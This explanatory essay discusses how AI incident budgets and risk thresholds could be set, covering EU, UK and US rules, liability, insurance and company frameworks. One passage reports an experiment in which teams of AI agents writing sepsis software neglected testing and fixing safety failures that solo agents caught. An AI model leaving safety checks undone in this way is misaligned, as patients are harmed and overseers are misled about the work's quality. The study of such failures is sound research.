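AI developers mostly base their limits on what a model can do. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these limits capability thresholds and contrast them with risk thresholds, which directly limit how likely a given amount of harm may be. They think risk thresholds are more principled but harder to apply reliably. They recommend choosing a risk threshold first, using it to help set the capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions.

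Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 2%. If a company decides that its model must not raise this by more than one percentage point, the chance per attempt can rise to at most 0.15%. Experts then judge which test results would indicate that the model helps attackers that much, and the company adopts those results as its capability threshold. Every step involves guesswork, but outsiders can identify the specific guesses they dispute.

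The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, follows part of this approach. Developers who sign must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based at least on the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also add a safety margin, justify their criteria, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be in words instead of numbers, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

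CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code lets each developer choose its own acceptable level of risk instead of setting a common limit, but the developer must choose in advance, so it can't relax the standard just before a release. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

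Company policies define severe harm more precisely than they limit its probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI says it considers the probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but it gives no maximum. The British guidance also uses a threshold of 50 deaths, and it gives a maximum tolerable frequency for such accidents.

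Anthropic once promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did, but it has moved away from that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a responsible developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The company now recommends safety standards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet them alone. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It is unclear from that wording whether doubling a tiny risk would count as significant.

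Many developers measure how much risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times the original.

### Should anyone put a number on catastrophic risk?

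The usual objection is that the estimates are too uncertain. Aircraft engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks on power grids. An article on the OECD's AI policy website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, includes this problem among its cautions about setting limits for AI by analogy with aviation and nuclear power. In the example of the company with 2,000,000 tasks a month, five years of good data were consistent with risks that differed by a factor of 100.

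A risk estimate can also be falsely reassuring, especially when the people who calculate it want permission to go ahead. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

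Others object on moral grounds that an allowance for deaths becomes permission to cause them. A fraud allowance could also be treated as permission, but that mistake would be much worse when lives are at stake.

Koessler and colleagues reply that developers who refuse to choose a number still implicitly tolerate some level of risk. A company that releases a model accepts whatever risk comes with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the same point about one company, which scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company's policy refers to "acceptable" risk without defining it, so its capability thresholds serve as an implicit tolerance.

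This reply is a convincing argument for stating a tolerance, but it doesn't improve the estimates. The shuttle example supports both sides. The managers' figure was worthless as reassurance, but because the managers and engineers had both given numbers, Feynman could show that they disagreed by a factor of 1,000. If both groups had only called the risk acceptable, he would have had much less to investigate.

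A sensible compromise is to publish a range with its assumptions and use it to decide which safeguards to add, without treating any figure as a pass mark. The British rule for nuclear plants helps answer the moral objection because it requires plants to do more than stay below the upper limit.

A weakness of capability thresholds is that they can give a company a reason not to declare that it has reached one. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that this incentive was one of the justifications for changing the policy. States that saved millions by finding fewer SNAP errors had a similar incentive.

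### What can an allowance of zero mean?

Most people would probably choose an allowance of zero for the worst harms. The National Health Service in England tried this in 2009, when it began using a list of "never events", which now includes surgery on the wrong part of the body and instruments left inside a patient. The list is meant to cover only mistakes that hospitals can prevent by following existing safety guidance.

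Hospitals in England still reported roughly 400 never events a year in the early 2020s. That count doesn't show that the list of never events failed, because better reporting raises it and nobody knows how many events there would have been without the list. But England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch concluded in 2021 that several kinds of event had no strong barrier to prevent them, even though they were on the list, and recommended removing them.

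Financial penalties have a mixed record as well. The health service dropped its fines for never events in 2018, partly because they discouraged openness. In 2008 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain complications they had caused. Teresa Waters and colleagues found in 2015 that two kinds of catheter infection declined faster afterwards, while falls and pressure sores didn't. Hospitals had well-tested methods for preventing the infections, but much weaker ones for preventing falls and pressure sores.

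A tolerated loss rate of zero therefore works best as a design rule. Hospitals can use feeding tubes that don't fit the connectors for intravenous lines, so a tired nurse can't join them by mistake. Institutions can likewise withhold the permission an AI agent would need to cause a disaster. If the agent needs to delete records, they can keep the backups where it can't reach them, so that losing the data takes at least two failures, as in the FAA's rule.

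A company can also count the times an agent gets past one safeguard and is stopped by another. These near misses are more common than disasters, so a budget for them can give some warning. The company might investigate every attempted deletion that reaches the last safeguard, and withdraw the agents' access to customers' records after the second such attempt in a quarter. The European code lists near misses among the reasons for a developer to reconsider whether its model's risks are acceptable.

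This approach is weaker when the harm comes from what a user learns. Once a model has given someone workable instructions for a weapon, the developer has no second safeguard of its own. A limit of zero then requires that the model can't or won't give the instructions, or that only vetted people can use the model. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies after the first incident, so it has to apply any limit before release.

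## Who should set an AI incident budget?

The party that sets an incident budget decides how many failures other people have to put up with before anything changes. Ideally it would bear the losses itself, hold the data needed to count them, and have the power to enforce the consequence when the allowance runs out. No candidate does all three well:

| Who might set the budget | Does it bear the loss? | Does it have the data? | Can it enforce the consequence? |
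|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Rarely, unless a court or contract makes it pay | Yes, across many customers | Yes, by restricting the model |
| Organisation that deploys the model | Partly, through refunds and lost custom | Yes, for its own tasks | Yes, by removing permissions |
| Customers, by contract | Yes | Only what they notice or negotiate to see | Only by claiming credits or leaving |
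| Insurers | Up to the policy limit | What policyholders disclose | By raising prices or refusing cover |
| Sector regulator | No | What it can demand | Yes, within its powers |
| Legislature | No | Very little | Yes, but slowly |
| Courts | No | What the two sides produce | Yes, after the harm |

### Developers and deployers

A developer can see how its model behaves for many customers, so it has the best chance of spotting a flaw that affects thousands of them at once. It can also restrict the model everywhere within hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle severe risks. The main precedent for developers setting their own incident budgets is the capability thresholds that AI companies write for themselves.

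However, a developer loses money when it restricts a model, while other people bear most of the harm the model causes. Suppose a day's pause would cost a developer $3 million in profit and prevent $5 million of harm, of which the developer would have paid $500,000. The pause would save $2 million overall but leave the developer $2.5 million worse off. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in a press release (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September, a coalition of campaign groups made the same case in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), which asks Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

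The organisation that deploys an AI system knows what tasks the system does and how much harm a mistake can do. It can remove one permission without switching off the whole system. It may also be held responsible for the system's mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in February 2024, as Haykel recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025).

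But a deployer that rents its model may not know when the model has changed, and a small deployer runs too few tasks to measure a low failure rate. A deployer also keeps the savings from replacing staff, while its customers bear some of the harm from the extra mistakes.

### Customers and insurers

Customers bear losses directly, and a large customer can write a limit into its contract, as business customers of online services already do. Small customers usually have to accept the seller's terms. Suppose a shop pays $2,000 a month for an agent and gets a 10% credit for any month in which the agent exceeds its limit. If the agent sends the shop's prices to a competitor and the shop loses $10,000 of business, the $200 credit covers 2% of the loss. Contracts also don't protect people outside the agreement whom the agent harms.

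An insurer has its own money at stake and can compare many policyholders. Policies that pay out when an AI system's error rate rises already contain a negotiated limit. But an insurer has little reason to care about harm beyond its maximum payout. If a policy covers $5 million, a $1 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $5 million one. Insurers would set better limits for disasters if the law required much more cover, although some might then refuse to sell it.

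### What difference would liability make?

A court can influence how many failures occur without setting a number, by making the people who could have prevented the harm pay for it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) works out who should pay by looking for the rule that minimises the combined cost of harm and precautions, much as Becker did for crime.

The law can assign losses in three ways. With no liability, losses stay with whoever suffers them. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

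Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read 100,000 scans a year. It misreads 200 of them in ways that harm patients, at an average cost of $50,000, or $10 million in total. A human second reader would cost $20 a scan, or $2 million, and catch half of these mistakes. The second reader is clearly worth having, but the hospital's own costs depend on the rule:

| Rule | Hospital's cost without a second reader | With one | Does it hire one? |
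|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2.0m | No |
| Negligence, if courts expect a second reader | $10.0m | $2.0m | Yes |
| Strict liability | $10.0m | $7.0m | Yes |
| Strict liability, but patients recover only 30% of the harm | $3.0m | $3.5m | No |

Strict liability has the advantage that the court doesn't need to know how many misread scans are acceptable. The hospital compares the costs and arrives at 100 by itself. It would also keep looking for cheap ways to prevent those 100, whereas under negligence it owes nothing for them. But strict liability can fail because many patients will never learn that an AI system misread their scan. If patients are compensated for less than 40% of the harm, the hospital saves money by doing without the second reader (last row).

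A negligence rule would still give the hospital a financial reason to use a second reader at a 30% recovery rate, because it would pay $3 million without one and $2 million with one. But the court would then have to decide how much care is enough, which is nearly as hard as setting a budget.

Herbosch would divide responsibility according to what each party could know. Developers of highly complex systems should face strict liability, because they can't fully predict how their systems will behave and so can't warn deployers about every danger. A deployer's duty of care should grow with the information it has. If a developer has told a hospital that its system often misses small fractures in children, the hospital should check children's scans more carefully. People who never chose to rely on the system, such as a cyclist hit by a partly automated car or a hospital patient, should have a claim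 against both the developer and the deployer.

This theory also implies that beating human performance isn't enough. A doctor who uses an outdated system may be negligent even if it reads scans better than most doctors, because a better one is reasonably available. A budget set permanently at the human failure rate would therefore allow too many failures as systems improved.

The main argument against making companies pay for all the harm their AI causes is that some of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. If a driver-assistance system prevents crashes, other road users gain, but the manufacturer can't charge them. Full liability might then discourage a useful product. Herbosch would use insurance schemes or subsidies to address this, so that victims don't bear the cost. That seems fairer, but someone would have to estimate the benefits to other people, and the manufacturer would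 benefit from a high estimate.

In practice, liability is slow and uncertain. Haykel reports that makers of automated vehicles escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when an American jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash. The verdict came six years after the crash, which is too slow for a budget with a 30-day period. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Congresswoman Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

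Haykel discusses two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. One is a no-fault fund, which could pay victims quickly but would need other rules to make companies careful. The other gives companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept measures such as outside audits. Granting that immunity for staying within an incident budget would be a mistake, because a company permitted 1,000 failures could cause them all without being liable, and a company that counted its failures honestly could exceed its budget and lose its immunity.

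### Can firms set the limit while supervisors check it?

British financial regulators already divide the job this way. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require firms to identify their important services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each. This is the most disruption the firm could allow before the harm became intolerable. The firm must then show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby (2026) notes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that the duty to stay within these tolerances has applied in full since 2025.

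The arrangement uses the firm's knowledge of its own service but gives someone outside the firm the power to question the number. It also suits a sector in which a payments company and a pension provider need very different limits. An impact tolerance isn't quite an incident budget, though, because it usually applies to one disruption at a time. A bank with a tolerance of 24 hours could have a 20-hour outage every month without exceeding it, whereas a budget would add the outages together.

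Impact tolerances also miss a common kind of AI failure. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores loan applications. When the bank starts lending to a new group of customers, the model still answers on time, but its scores become less accurate. The usual measure doesn't detect this failure because the service never stopped.

Shelby's remedy is to extend the tolerance from outages to wrong outputs. A firm would decide in advance how inaccurate its system can become before the firm treats the service as failed and switches to a fallback. Suppose a bank scores 10,000 applications a week, and experts recheck a random 500 and normally find 15 wrong scores, or 3%. The bank could set its limit at 6%, so staff would take back the decisions if the experts found more than 30 wrong scores in a week's sample.

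The fallback needs enough staff to do the work. If a person needs half an hour per application, the bank would need more than 130 full-time staff to process all 10,000 applications each week. A bank that had kept only 40 could process about 3,000, and the other 7,000 applicants would have to wait. As Shelby puts it, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Any estimate of what the AI system saves should subtract the cost of keeping those staff.

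The proposal is promising, but Shelby illustrates it with invented cases and reports no results from firms that have tried it. Shelby also acknowledges that a firm will struggle to monitor a model accessed through a supplier's interface, which may change without notice. New rules are unlikely to require the proposal, because the Financial Conduct Authority has said that it doesn't plan any specifically for AI. Supervisors would have to apply the idea through existing rules.

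Unlike the firms they supervise, regulators can look across the sector. A bank may not know that its competitors depend on the same model and could all fail on the same day. Britain's finance ministry can already designate suppliers as critical when their failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators then supervise them directly.

But checking takes staff, and many uses of AI have no specialist regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for outside assessments before models are released would bind only as far as the responsible American agency, CAISI, had the capacity to keep up with new models. The government might manage the assessments itself for the roughly five leading developers, but it couldn't do the same for every shop and hospital that uses their models.

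### What does the law require in December 2026?

A legislature can protect people who have no contract with an AI company, and it can bind firms that would never adopt a budget voluntarily. But it acts slowly, and a single number works badly for very different uses, as the American 10% test for improper payments shows. So far, legislators have mostly required companies to report incidents without setting a tolerated number.

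| Measure | Status | Main duties | Numbers that apply to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in effect | Companies report serious incidents | Usually 15 days to report, or 10 after a death |
| California's SB 53 | In effect | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours to report |
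| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors | None |

The EU's 15-day and 10-day deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The deadlines will probably have little effect until the main rules for those systems apply. The EU has deferred those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The deferral is now law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval in June, and the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October, lists the amending regulation as adopted.

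The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were meant to follow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has merely given itself more time. That time could help regulators set an incident budget, because they could base the limit on two years of incident reports. But companies don't yet have to provide those reports for most high-risk systems.

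Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU, though only once they learn of them.

California lets developers design their own safety practices and gives the state powers to check them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since companies have much of the expertise. According to the paper, California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The paper also calls on California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A regulator couldn't calculate an incident rate if it learned only of the worst cases.

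The White House accord relies even more on the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could specify how companies must count incidents, which would be useful even without a limit. But an auditor needs a benchmark, and the long dispute between Britain's benefits department and its auditor shows that it is awkward to agree on one after the audits have started.

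*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals by members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is close to what Herbosch recommends. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would start only after 18 months.

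None of the measures in the table sets a numerical limit on incidents. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office mentions such a limit in the bills. The numbers in these rules mostly set deadlines or define severity.

A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This threshold applies to the severity of a single event, so a model that caused ten separate $100 million losses might never reach it, whereas an incident budget would count all ten. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is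 much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

### Who owns the number inside a company?

Even a well-chosen limit won't work if everyone in the company assumes someone else is watching it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment with teams of AI agents to show how this can happen. The agents, which were Anthropic's models, were asked to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the models had to choose between the safety goal and the cost limit.

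Each model did the task alone and as a team, with one manager agent dividing the work among eight coders. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the software the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs that matched on those three behaviours. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, explains most of the difference. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller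 and this explanation fitted less well.

Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, helped with most of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone.

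The result is directly useful to a company that runs teams of agents, although the researchers tested only Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence about people, because the agents had no careers to protect and no long-standing colleagues, and developers train them to stay within their instructions.

Psychologists have found similar behaviour in people, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. But Richard Philpot and colleagues found in 2019 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten real public conflicts recorded by security cameras.

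A company can reasonably conclude that one named person should own each allowance, but that person also needs authority. The safety lead in the experiment could change anyone's code. A human equivalent would need the power to restrict an agent without first persuading the person who sells it. Google usually makes the product manager the owner, which works for minor failures that mostly annoy the company's own customers. For serious failures, the product manager has too much to gain from keeping the agent running.

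British finance offers a stronger model because its rules make individual senior managers accountable for important services. Shelby would make the same managers accountable for the AI systems behind those services, and thinks there is a gap in accountability if a manager can't describe the fallback for a critical system. But the managers shouldn't count the incidents themselves. The states that reviewed their own food-benefit errors showed the risk of letting people produce the numbers they are accountable for.

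### Which setter for which tier?

The best setter depends on the harm, because the people who bear the loss change as failures get worse. A reasonable division would be:

| Severity tier | Who proposes the allowance | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wrong date on an invitation | The deploying organisation | Its customers, when they agree the contract |
| Serious, such as a leaked price list | The deploying organisation, with failure data from the developer | A sector regulator, while insurers charge more for loose limits |
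| Severe, such as a death or a break-in to someone else's computers | A regulator, under a law that lists the events with an allowance of zero | The legislature |

The two sides of a contract bear nearly all the loss from minor failures and can agree on a limit themselves. A regulator that tried to approve every such limit would have little time for other work.

Serious failures often harm people outside the contract, so the deployer needs someone to answer to. The British arrangement fits this tier best. Where there is no regulator, accountability depends more on liability and insurance, which leave out victims who never find out what happened. Developers should have to tell deployers about model changes and about failures that other customers have reported, since a deployer can't set a sensible limit without this information.

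No company should be able to set its own allowance for severe failures. A legislature can define the events, and a regulator can withdraw permission after the first one. California's regulator withdrew permission on freeways after repeated incursions. Courts can then award compensation to the victims. For disasters that have never happened, the law also has to limit risk before release, because neither the developer's shareholders nor its insurer would bear most of the loss.

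People who agree on this division could still disagree about who writes the standards. California and the White House trust companies to design their own controls, which outsiders then check. The campaign groups that signed the letter published by ARI want the government to write binding standards, but the Financial Conduct Authority doubts that rules written for AI would stay current. Anthropic would limit the power to block a model to cases of imminent catastrophe, whereas the MONITOR Act would require every developer of an advanced model to seek approval first.

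Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act also differ over evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government evaluators, but Congress would have to fund enough of them.
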